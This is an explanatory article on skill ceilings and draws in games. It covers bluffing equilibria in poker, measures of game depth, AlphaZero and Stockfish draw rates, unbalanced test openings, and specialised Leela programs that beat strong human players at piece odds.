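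Chess engines express an advantage in units of roughly one pawn. According to *a chess firewall at zero* (2016), chess software commonly labels a lead of 1.5 as decisive, with many exceptions, and some programs treat anything within 0.3 of zero as equal. Suppose that White starts 0.2 ahead and needs to be 1.5 ahead to win. During the game, Black's inaccuracies give away 0.9 and White's give away 0.3, so White finishes 0.8 ahead and the game is a draw. If White had played perfectly, the lead would have been 1.1, which is still a draw. Real errors don't add up this neatly, since an engine's score is only an estimate, but the example shows how a skill ceiling arises when both players' errors are too small to produce a decisive lead and more skill no longer changes the result.

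The ceiling therefore depends on how often the weaker side makes a mistake big enough to turn a draw into a loss. Suppose a defender makes 40 moves a game, each with a 1% chance of being such a mistake. A perfect opponent wins if the defender makes at least one and draws otherwise, so the chance of a win is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The table gives the same calculation for more reliable defenders, with the Elo gap that matches each expected score.

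| Chance of a losing mistake per move | Perfect opponent wins | Expected score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 0.67 | 120 |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.52 | 14 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.502 | 1.4 |

By this calculation, a defender who loses one game in 25 to a perfect player is only 14 rating points below perfection. But the calculation assumes a fixed rate of mistakes, and a clever opponent can raise it. In game theory, all moves that keep the draw are equal, but some may be much harder to answer than others. A player who knows which of these moves people tend to answer wrongly will win more often than one who picks among them at random, though both play perfectly in the theoretical sense.

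### Why good play can require bluffing

A perfect chess player could publish their whole plan before the game and be no worse off, but in a game with hidden information, a published plan may reveal the hidden facts. A small betting game shows how the best players deal with this.

Alice and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Alice looks at her card, which is equally likely to be an ace or a queen. Bob always has a king, which loses to an ace and beats a queen. Alice may check or bet one more chip. If she checks, they compare cards at once. If she bets, Bob may fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, and after a call they compare cards.

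Alice should always bet with an ace, but with a queen she has to decide whether to bluff. If she never bluffs, Bob can safely fold whenever she bets, so she wins one chip with each ace, loses one with each queen, and averages zero. If she always bluffs, Bob can call every time, so she wins two chips with each ace, loses two with each queen, and again averages zero.

She does better by bluffing with a third of her queens, chosen at random, so that one bet in four is a bluff. When Bob folds, he loses one chip. When he calls, he loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips one time in four, so he also loses one chip on average. Whatever he does, Alice averages a third of a chip per hand. Bob can stop her from averaging more by calling two bets in three, also at random. The table shows Alice's average winnings in chips per hand.

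| | Bob never calls | Bob calls 1 in 3 | Bob calls 2 in 3 | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice never bluffs | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Alice bluffs with 1 queen in 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Alice always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The choice has to be random, as with the coin hidden in a fist, or Bob could eventually spot the pattern. If she rolls a die to choose, she can tell him the odds without helping him.

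Bluffing a third of the time as Alice and calling two-thirds of the time as Bob are equilibrium strategies. Alice's seat gains a third of a chip per hand on average and Bob's loses the same amount, so the players have to take equal turns in each seat. A player who follows these strategies then cannot lose on average against any opponent, but is not guaranteed to win on average, since two equilibrium players would break even. Luck can also decide a single hand, and even in the better seat, with both sides playing well, Alice loses four hands in nine.

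An equilibrium strategy can also earn less than another strategy would against a particular opponent. If Bob is timid and calls only one bet in three, Alice still earns 0.33 with her equilibrium strategy, but she could earn 0.67 by always bluffing. Adjusting to an opponent's habits like this is called exploitative play. The risk is that Bob notices and starts calling every bet, which drops Alice's average to zero. He might even have played timidly on purpose to get her to bluff more.

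Some mistakes do lose chips against an equilibrium strategy. If Alice checked with her aces while Bob kept to his equilibrium strategy, her average winnings would fall from a third of a chip to zero. An equilibrium player gains when the opponent makes a move that good play never includes, but not when the opponent mixes the right moves in the wrong proportions. Poker has many more decisions than this game, so people have many more chances to make mistakes that lose chips, which is how programs using near-equilibrium strategies have beaten professionals.

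### A poker game that is essentially solved

*Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) explains that the goal in games with hidden information is to find strategies near an equilibrium. Michael Bowling and colleagues did this in 2015 for heads-up limit hold'em, a version of Texas hold'em with two players and fixed bet sizes. Their program went through the game repeatedly, playing both sides. At each decision it recorded how much better each alternative would have done and shifted its probabilities towards the better ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies this produces approaches an equilibrium.

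Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" weakly solved because their strategy is extremely close to an equilibrium but not exactly one. An opponent who knew the whole strategy and played the best possible replies would win an average of about a thousandth of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not be 95% confident from the results that such a small profit wasn't luck. The solution also confirmed that the dealer has an advantage, of about 0.09 of a big blind per hand.

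No opponent can make a meaningful average profit against this strategy, however well they play, so a player who uses it has reached a kind of skill ceiling. But other players can still win more money than that player from a particular weak opponent.

### How many levels of skill a game has

In most contests, the play is far from perfect. In *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015) measured a game's room for skill by its depth, the length of the longest chain of players in which each wins at least 60% of games against the next. Each step in the chain is a difference of about 70 Elo points. They collected depth estimates of about 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon, and only 1 or 2 for poker.

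These figures come from different sources and eras, so they give only a rough ranking. They also depend on what counts as one contest. A player who wins 55% of single games doesn't add a link to the chain, but would if each contest were a best-of-seven match, because the same player wins 61% of those. A low depth for poker therefore means only that skill takes longer to show, not that the game lacks it. A game can also be deep without being demanding. Cauwet and colleagues point out that a contest over who has the longest right foot would be very deep.

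Their experiments show how much the rules can change the effect of a given difference in skill. They used 15 versions of a Go program that differed only in how many trial games each one simulated before moving, from 50 to 750. In ordinary Go on a 9 × 9 board, the gaps between neighbouring versions added up to 349 Elo points. In Killall Go, where Black starts with extra stones and White wins by keeping a single stone alive, the gaps added up to 1,382 points when Black had four extra stones. A few unusually large gaps accounted for much of the difference between the two games, so it might be smaller with other players.

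The same experiments tested the Elo formula on large gaps. If the formula were right, the gaps along a chain of players would add up to the gap found by matching the strongest directly against the weakest, but they did not. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that the Elo model describes large differences poorly. They suggest a curve that levels off above 0 and below 1, so that the weaker player keeps some minimum chance of winning however large the gap. The mismatch weakens any estimate for two players who have never met and whose gap is calculated through a long chain of opponents.

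### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) hypothesised that, in the games people enjoy, the variety of styles that beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, is small at the lowest level of skill, large at low to middling levels and small again near the best play. Drawn with skill as height and this variety as width, such a game would look like a spinning top.

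They tested this on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Go on tiny boards and the video game StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 programs of varying strength, some of which tried to lose, and played them all against each other. They then found the equilibrium mix of programs, which no other program in the set could beat on average. The programs in that mix formed the top layer. They removed those programs, found the equilibrium mix among the rest to get the next layer, and repeated the process for the lower layers. In all nine games, the layers were widest in the middle and narrow at both ends.

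Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that the middle can be very wide. Go players could use their early moves to signal an identity number, then resign or play on according to a prearranged table of who beats whom. Any pattern of results is possible among such players, including a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them in which each beats the next. Nobody would seriously play this way, and Czarnecki and colleagues expect such circles to shrink as players get better. If they are right, a difference in style should upset a forecast less often when both players are very strong than when both are mediocre.

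The evidence for this has limits. The board games did not include chess and were small enough for programs to search deeply. The StarCraft II players all came from the training of one AI system, AlphaStar. That training created new players specifically to beat older ones, which partly explains the shape they formed.

Some of the games theorists studied did not have the shape at all. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. Its layers kept getting wider as skill increased, because a good player has to choose unpredictably among more and more plans. Kuhn poker, a three-card betting game similar to Alice and Bob's, showed a similar pattern. In games like these, even the best fixed plan loses to some other plan, so a very strong player who becomes predictable can lose to a weaker one who has worked out their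 plan.

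## Why games between the strongest chess programs end in draws

If chess is a draw under perfect play, as most experts believe, a game can have a winner only when one side makes a mistake bad enough to lose. The best programs rarely make one, and even fewer when they have longer to think. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game from its rules alone by playing against itself. The researchers trained one copy on classical chess and nine others on versions of chess that each change one main rule. Each copy then played itself 10,000 times at one second a move and 1,000 times at one minute a move. To keep the games from repeating, AlphaZero chose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favoring the moves it had examined most.

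| Rules | Draws at 1 second | Draws at 1 minute | White's score at 1 second | White's score at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 88.2% | 97.9% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Pawns may always advance two squares ("Torpedo") | 71.9% | 89.4% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Pawns may also advance two squares from the third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% | 53.6% | 50.9% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
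| Stalemate counts as a win | 86.1% | 97.1% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| Pawns may move sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% |
| Pawns may advance only one square | 88.9% | 98.8% | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Pawns may move backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |

In classical chess, raising the thinking time from one second a move to one minute cut the share of decisive games from about 12% to 2%. At one second, Black made enough mistakes for White to win 7.7% of the games, compared with 1.8% at one minute.

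White's falling score is also evidence that chess is a draw under perfect play. If the first move were enough to win, White's score should eventually climb towards 100% as both sides improved, but in all ten versions it moved closer to 50%. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that all ten may be draws under perfect play. The evidence is limited because the same program played both sides and could have missed the same winning plans as White and as Black.

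### Rules that make the game harder to hold

The Torpedo version had the lowest draw rate at both speeds. Its pawns can reach the far side of the board quickly, and in 29% of the fast games a pawn promoted with one of the new double moves. A defender who loses a little time may therefore lose the game. In the version without castling, kings stay exposed for longer, and Black can no longer use the Berlin Defence. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, used that opening to draw games against Kasparov in their 2000 title match. Pawns that can move backwards help the defender by covering squares they had left weak.

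Counting stalemate as a win turns some drawn endings into wins, so a player needs a smaller lead to win. Chess players have long debated whether this would lead to far fewer draws at the top level. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a journal article on the same experiment, reports a reduction in draws of 2.4% at one second a move and only 0.8% at one minute. Kramnik thinks the effect is small because a good defender can nearly always hold the game without stalemate.

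The researchers had no independent measure of how well AlphaZero played each version of chess, so some of the differences may come from training. The players matter at least as much as the rules. In a January 2020 tournament in Chennai played without castling, 89% of the games had a winner. When AlphaZero played itself under the same rule at one minute a move, only 3% did.

But weaker play does not always mean fewer draws. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, can be set to play at roughly the level of a human with a given rating. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports two rounds of games between copies limited in this way. In the first, 1.1% of games were draws at the 1320 setting and 16.2% at 2500. In the second, which used a different processor and newly written code, the draw rates were 18.8% at 1320, 12.7% at 2000 and 24.2% at 2500.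 Nearly a third of the second round's draws at 1320 were games stopped at a limit of 150 moves a side, and in some of these neither player may have been good enough to finish off a winning position. All these draw rates are far below AlphaZero's.

### Starting from unequal positions

The choice of opening can also make draws less common. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play 1,000 fast games of classical chess from each of four openings that are not considered the soundest. The draw rate fell to between 70% and 78%. In one of the four, the King's Gambit, where White offers a pawn on the second move, Black won 234 games and White won 63.

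People who test chess programs now deliberately use unbalanced openings, which are prescribed sets of first moves that leave one side clearly better. Stefan Pohl's *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* takes them from games between people rated at least 2200. He cuts each game off after six or eight moves, has a strong program evaluate the position for ten seconds, and sorts the positions by the size of White's advantage, measured in pawns.

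To show the effect, Pohl matched Stockfish 16 against Torch 1, another top program, for 1,000 games from each of several sets of openings. Each program had three minutes a game plus one second a move.

| White's advantage after the opening | Stockfish wins | Draws | Torch wins | Stockfish's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64 | 916 | 20 | 52.2% | 15 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 335 | 569 | 96 | 62.0% | 85 |
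| 0.95 to 1.04 | 380 | 456 | 164 | 60.8% | 77 |
| 1.05 to 1.14 | 425 | 356 | 219 | 60.3% | 73 |

Switching from balanced openings to the mildest unbalanced ones cut the draw rate from 91.6% to 56.9% and raised the measured gap from 15 rating points to 85, although the programs and their thinking time stayed the same. With 91.6% of the games drawn, the measured gap could not have exceeded 29 points, however much stronger Stockfish was. Each figure describes how the programs do from particular starting positions, so neither 15 nor 85 is the true gap between them. A prediction that Stockfish would win a given game would have been right 6% of the time from the balanced openings and 34% of the time from the unbalanced ones.

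A lead of about 0.9 for White uses up most of Black's draw margin before the programs make a move of their own. An inaccuracy that would be harmless from the normal starting position can then lose the game. Programs scale their evaluations differently, so the 0.9 is not directly comparable with the lead of 1.5 that some chess software labels decisive. Making one player start without a piece is a cruder way to use up the margin.

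### Playing each opening from both sides

White has the better position in these openings, so the result of a single game would depend mostly on which program played White. Testers therefore have two programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, and compare their scores over the two games.

If program A wins with White and draws with Black, it wins the pair 1½–½. The pair finishes 1–1 if both games are draws, but also if the opening is so good for White that each program wins with White. In that case, the two decisive games give no evidence about which program is better.

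The site NextChessMove (2025) tests each new build of Stockfish against Stockfish 15, from 2022. A build from September 2025 played 20,000 games from unbalanced openings, winning 8,183, drawing 9,557 and losing 2,260. The site also lists the build's scores in the 10,000 pairs of games.

| New build's score in the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 5 | 307 | 3,534 | 6,068 | 86 |

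The new build lost 11% of its games but only 3% of its pairs. It lost both games in the five pairs with a score of 0 and one game in each of the 307 pairs with a score of ½, for a total of 317 losses. The other 1,943 losses must have come from level pairs in which each program won once, since the remaining 1,591 level pairs were two draws each. In those 1,943 pairs, almost one in five of all pairs, the opening probably gave White an advantage that neither program could defend against, so the new build's loss is little evidence of its strength.

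Even more lopsided openings produce more of these wasted pairs. In Pohl's matches, Torch's wins rose from 96 to 219 as White's advantage grew, although Torch had not improved. The measured gap shrank from 85 points to 73, which may be partly due to chance. Pohl advises testers to aim for a draw rate of 45% to 60% and to choose milder openings if the rate falls below that range.

A tester raised the same problem in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion on the Stockfish project's GitHub page. He played two copies of Stockfish against each other, letting one examine 200,000 positions a move and the other 100,000. In 1,000 games from 500 openings, the weaker copy still won 122. He concluded that in about a quarter of the openings, even twice the search effort could not win the pair of games. A project representative replied that the developers were tracking the problem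 but saw no urgent need to change the openings.

Even a well-chosen unbalanced opening limits how large a rating gap can appear, because the side with the worse position almost never wins. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing (vs. latest Stockfish release)*, reports 39,000 games between recent versions of Stockfish and close relatives, with half an hour per side plus five seconds a move. Black won 41 of them, or 0.1%. If Black never wins, a program can at best win every game with White and draw every game with Black. That gives a score of 75%, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points.

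### The Top Chess Engine Championship

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) runs long matches between programs on powerful computers. Each season ends with a match called the superfinal, now 100 games long. Chessdom, a chess news site, lists the results of the superfinals that Stockfish has won, including these:

| Superfinal ended | Opponent | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
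| February 2019 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| February 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| November 2022 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| October 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| January 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws fell from 81 in each of the two 2019 matches to 36 in 2026, when Stockfish beat Reckless by 59 points to 41. The programs had improved a great deal by then, so the fall in draws does not mean that they had become more careless. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the January 2026 version of Stockfish between 270 and 425 rating points above the November 2018 version, depending on the time limit.

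The difference lies in the openings. TCEC's organisers say in their FAQ that closely matched programs draw nearly 90% of their games from balanced openings at long time limits. They therefore use more lopsided openings in the later stages, where the programs are stronger. When they wrote the FAQ, they hoped for a draw rate of 65% to 80% in the superfinal, and expected this to become harder to achieve as programs improved. By 2025 the openings had become more extreme. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes 50 openings that mostly give one side a lead between 0.90 and 1.10, which puts them "on the edge of a win and a draw". The match that followed had 43 draws.

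The organisers want entertaining games, but they also want the better program to win. They point out that if 95 games out of 100 were draws, the champion might have won three games to the opponent's two. Any five decisive games must split at least 3–2 one way or the other, so the result could easily be luck. In the superfinal that ended in February 2021, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero had won only five games each after 70 games, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recalls in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three.

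The programs in the superfinals changed as well as the openings, so the superfinals are not a controlled experiment. The 2023 world championships for chess programs, in Valencia, come closer to one. The programs there normally chose their own openings from prepared libraries. *The future of computer chess tournaments*, a report by one of the organisers, concludes that all such games are likely to be draws unless one side has much weaker hardware. A program called Jonny kept to the main lines of well-known openings and drew every game, even when it ran on a cluster of 100 computers.

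In the speed event at Valencia, all four programs were level after 12 rounds, and most of the wins had come from technical faults or from operators entering the wrong move. The organisers added six more rounds in which each pair of programs played a prescribed position from both sides. Four of those 12 games had a winner, and none of the wins came from a fault or an operator's mistake. Twelve games is a very small sample, but the programs and the room were the same as in the earlier rounds, and Pohl's much larger matches show the same effect.

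### Correspondence chess

Top correspondence players choose their own openings, but about 95% of the games between them are draws. Glickman gives their use of strong chess programs as a main reason, since even the best analyst can hardly gain an advantage when both sides play nearly perfect moves. In 149,731 games between players rated exactly 50 points apart, draws became more common as playing strength rose. The increase seemed to level off only among the highest-rated players, where draws are already almost inevitable.

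The 34th correspondence world championship final began in December 2024. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, says that 54% of its games had finished by 23 August 2026 and that all of them were draws. The players had qualified through several earlier stages and had no assigned openings and plenty of time, but none had yet won a game by analysing better than an opponent. The unfinished games could still produce a winner.

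### Whether newer programs still beat older ones

Chess programs are still improving, and each version beats the last. The Stockfish developers report that Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. They announced gains of up to 46 points each for Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18. In Pohl's tests at half an hour a side, Stockfish 19 scored 63% against Stockfish 16, which was three years older, winning about 34% of the games, drawing 58% and losing 8%.

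Later versions have continued to improve. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) gives results for a build a year newer than the one described above. The newer build won 73% of its pairs against Stockfish 15, compared with 62% for the earlier build, though it had played only 250 pairs.

Pohl's and NextChessMove's tests use unbalanced openings. Pohl announced in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (2021) that the Stockfish project had adopted one of his sets of openings for testing proposed changes to the program. He expected this to cut the draw rate from around 90% to around 50%. In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, one anonymous contributor argued that new versions defeat earlier ones every year. Another replied that they do so from intentionally biased openings, and asked whether two wins and 998 draws in 1,000 games would count as "always"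 beating an opponent.

Measured gains are much smaller in games from balanced openings. Computer Chess Index uses a balanced set of openings and three time limits, the longest being a little over two minutes a game plus about a second a move. Stockfish 12, which introduced a neural network in 2020, rated 90 to 168 points above Stockfish 11. But Stockfish 17 rated only 7 to 17 points above Stockfish 16, and Stockfish 18 only 10 to 31 points above Stockfish 17.

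These small gains could mean that the programs have almost no room left to improve, or that they are still improving but can seldom win from an even start. Matches between two copies of one program with different thinking times help to distinguish these explanations, because the copy with more time is known to be stronger. The website rebel13.nl published a large set of these matches in October 2021. The table shows the results when one copy had two seconds a move and the other had one. The last column is calculated from the scores and draw rates.

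| Program | Approximate rating | Score with double time | Draws | Elo gain | Wins for each loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 67.3% | 39.2% | 121 | 3.6 |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 67.1% | 45.8% | 120 | 4.4 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 62.6% | 65.0% | 88 | 6.1 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 55.4% | 84.1% | 38 | 5.2 |

Doubling the time gained Fruit three times as many Elo points as it gained Stockfish 14. But the copy of Stockfish 14 with less time lost about five games for every one it won, a worse ratio than that of the copy of Fruit with less time. The extra second still gave Stockfish a large advantage in the games that had a winner, but far fewer of its games had one.

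Programmers had noticed this before. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a discussion on the computer chess forum TalkChess, one contributor reported that the benefit of each doubling of processor time shrinks much less as play improves if draws are left out. Another TalkChess discussion, *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, describes a rating based only on wins and losses. Such a rating shows more clearly than Elo that one program is better at chess than another, but it is a poor guide to whether that program will win the next game, because it ignores draws, which are the most likely result.

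More thinking time brings diminishing returns, and not only because of draws. With 16 seconds a move, Stockfish 14 scored 53.4% against a copy with eight seconds and drew 89% of the games. Against a copy with one second, it scored 66.8%. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the one-second copy made at least one losing mistake in every game it lost from a balanced opening, so a program rated around 3565 at that speed still had room to improve.

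Past predictions of a ceiling have also come too early. According to rebel13.nl, some people said in the 1990s that all games would be draws once the top programs could look 14 half-moves ahead. Stockfish 14 looked about 29 half-moves ahead on average with a single processor core and could still lose. In *Doubling of time control*, another TalkChess discussion, a contributor roughly estimated that at a rating of about 3700 to 3800 on one widely used list, the program Komodo would stop benefiting from doubled time and would draw all its games against itself.

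Programs can also improve by getting faster. The Stockfish developers say that Stockfish 17 can analyse a game at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 with roughly the same quality. That is a large gain for someone studying chess, even if the two versions would draw nearly every game against each other if given plenty of time.

AlphaZero's slower games give a rough idea of how little a perfect player might gain from an even start. At one minute a move, Black lost 1.8% of the classical games and White lost 0.3%. If a perfect player took over one side, alternating colours, and the other side kept losing at the same rates, the perfect player would win about 1% of the games and draw the rest, a gap of about four Elo points. The true gap would be larger, because AlphaZero must have failed to punish some of its own mistakes and a perfect player could also steer towards positions that AlphaZero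 handles badly. The perfect player would never lose, but it might still be unlikely to win a particular game.

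## Handicap matches and exploits in which the weaker side wins

Chess players of very different strength have long evened out their games by giving odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Starting without a rook or queen is far worse than playing an unbalanced opening that leaves one side close to losing. The stronger player should then lose against correct play, and can win only if the opponent makes mistakes.

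### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 at several handicaps. titotal's strength was about 1100 on FIDE's scale and Stockfish's about 3549. The Elo formula gives the weaker side one chance in 1.3 million when there is no handicap. titotal used the strongest setting on the chess site Lichess, which gives Stockfish one second per move.

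| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's results | 95% confidence interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss | 55% to 99.7% |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses | 7% to 93% |
| Rook | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw | 0.1% to 11% |
| Knight | a few | all lost | |

The intervals in the last column are wide because the samples are small. Four games at two-bishop odds are hardly enough to distinguish an even contest from a lopsided one. At rook odds, titotal stopped after the first win, which tends to inflate the observed win rate.

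In the queen-odds games, titotal tried to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), titotal started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops had been exchanged, the count was 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%. The exchanges also left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps. It still won pawns and sometimes a whole piece, but these gains rarely made up for the missing queen.

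Rook odds were much harder because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms. By the time the extra rook came into play, titotal had usually lost most of the advantage.

Stockfish's method of choosing moves also helped titotal. It looks for the move that does best against the strongest reply, and when it is a queen down, every move loses against that reply. Its search therefore gives little weight to avoiding exchanges or to finding moves that an amateur would struggle to answer. titotal offered the experiment as evidence that greater resources can beat greater intelligence, and suspected that a grandmaster might do better at rook odds by choosing traps to suit a particular opponent.

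### What a handicap is worth in rating points

One way to value a handicap is to find the rating gap at which it makes a game even. titotal broke even with Stockfish at two-bishop odds, so the bishops were worth about 2,450 rating points between those two players. This figure is very rough, since it rests on only four games and the Elo formula describes such large gaps poorly.

Handicaps are worth much less between humans, and even less between weak players. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated the value of a knight at different levels of play from his long experience of giving odds to students.

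| Stronger player | Weaker player | Worth of a knight |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 points |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 points |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 points |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 points |

Kaufman put the value of starting with an extra piece at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an International Master (the title below grandmaster), and at perhaps 50 points between average eight-year-olds. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so an extra one at the start matters less in their games.

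Tests between programs gave a different pattern. *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (Hintze, 2022) reports matches between copies of Stockfish 11 that looked one to 20 moves ahead, with 20 different handicaps. Losing a piece lowered the ratings of the weakest and strongest copies more than those of the middling ones, and the weakest copies' ratings fell most. The pattern may differ because even a weak setting of Stockfish doesn't overlook simple captures as a beginner does. The rating calculation also needed a lot of adjustment, since the first ratings ran from about −2500 to 5000. Hintze warns that no program plays like a human.

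The two sources agree better on which pieces matter. Kaufman now helps to run a group of programs that specialise in giving odds. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a TalkChess discussion from December 2025, he estimates from their games that at the start, if one particular pawn counts as 1, a knight is worth 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. The usual count values a rook at 5 and two bishops at 6, but Kaufman's estimates put them at 4 and 7. That fits titotal's experience and Hintze's surprising result that losing a bishop and a pawn is a bigger handicap than losing a rook.

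### Programs that play for human mistakes

The programs Kaufman works on are versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The first versions used the ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, they performed at a Lichess rating of about 1800 at queen odds in games of moderate length. They played poorly with some handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) says that when bishops were missing, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the squares they would have guarded.

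The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. They generated training games in which a Leela network always played the side with a piece missing, against a network that imitates humans. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the developers, explains in the TalkChess discussion that the new network learns to play well for the side giving odds and to predict human moves for the other. The developers used 100,000 games at first and later 400,000 or more. They started from a strong existing network, which took fewer games than training from scratch, which would take millions.

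A change to the search brought another large gain in February 2025. Like AlphaZero, Leela examines a position by following possible lines of play thousands of times. An ordinary search focuses more and more on the moves that turn out best for the side to move, so the replies it predicts get better the longer it runs. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed this for the opponent's moves only. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops updating its estimate of how likely each reply is.

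Suppose Leela is evaluating a trap in which the opponent's natural reply loses and an obscure one wins. After 40 visits, 30 have gone to the natural reply and 10 to the obscure one. With thousands more visits, an ordinary search would find that the obscure reply wins, send nearly all its visits there and reject the trap. Joshi's search keeps the ratio at three to one, so it still values the trap as a 75% chance of winning, and it can use all the extra visits to improve Leela's own play.

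Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary search got worse beyond a certain point because it rejected traps that this opponent would have fallen into, while Joshi's search kept improving. In online games against humans, Joshi's search raised the programs' ratings by about 150 points.

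This is exploitative play, like bluffing more often against a timid opponent, and carries the same kind of risk. Kaufman (2025) says in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the queen-odds program allowed only 40 visits for the opponent's replies, which probably explains why it occasionally made a simple blunder. Mcgowan says that newer versions use part of the search for ordinary analysis to prevent most of these blunders.

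The resulting style is the opposite of what titotal encountered. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position. Leela also uses unusual pawn structures that few people have experience facing.

### Results against strong players

Komodo Dragon, an earlier program, won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three matches at knight odds against grandmasters. The specialised Leela programs have done far better. The table combines results from Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Times are for each player, with the seconds added after every move.

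| Handicap | Human side | Time | Leela wins | Draws | Leela losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 min + 10 s | 14 | 2 | 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, a top blitz player | 3 min + 2 s | 13 | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 7 | 5 | 2 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 39 | 11 | 9 | 75% |
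| Rook | Club event in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 18 | 8 | 5 | 71% |

The Jerusalem event, in November 2025, was the strictest test. The players competed in person, which made cheating with a computer much harder, and they could earn money for wins and draws. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Its results at rook odds correspond to a performance rating of 2321, the rating of a player who would be expected to get that score. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so the true figure may be higher.

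Leela did better against the titled players in the field, with a performance rating of 2417. The program is configured for an opponent strong enough to make the game even, so it may repeat moves for a draw if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on.

The five human wins came from simplifying into a winning endgame, which was also titotal's method. This required very accurate play. By Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, nobody won with less than 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela seldom won because the human made an obvious blunder. It kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something or ran short of time.

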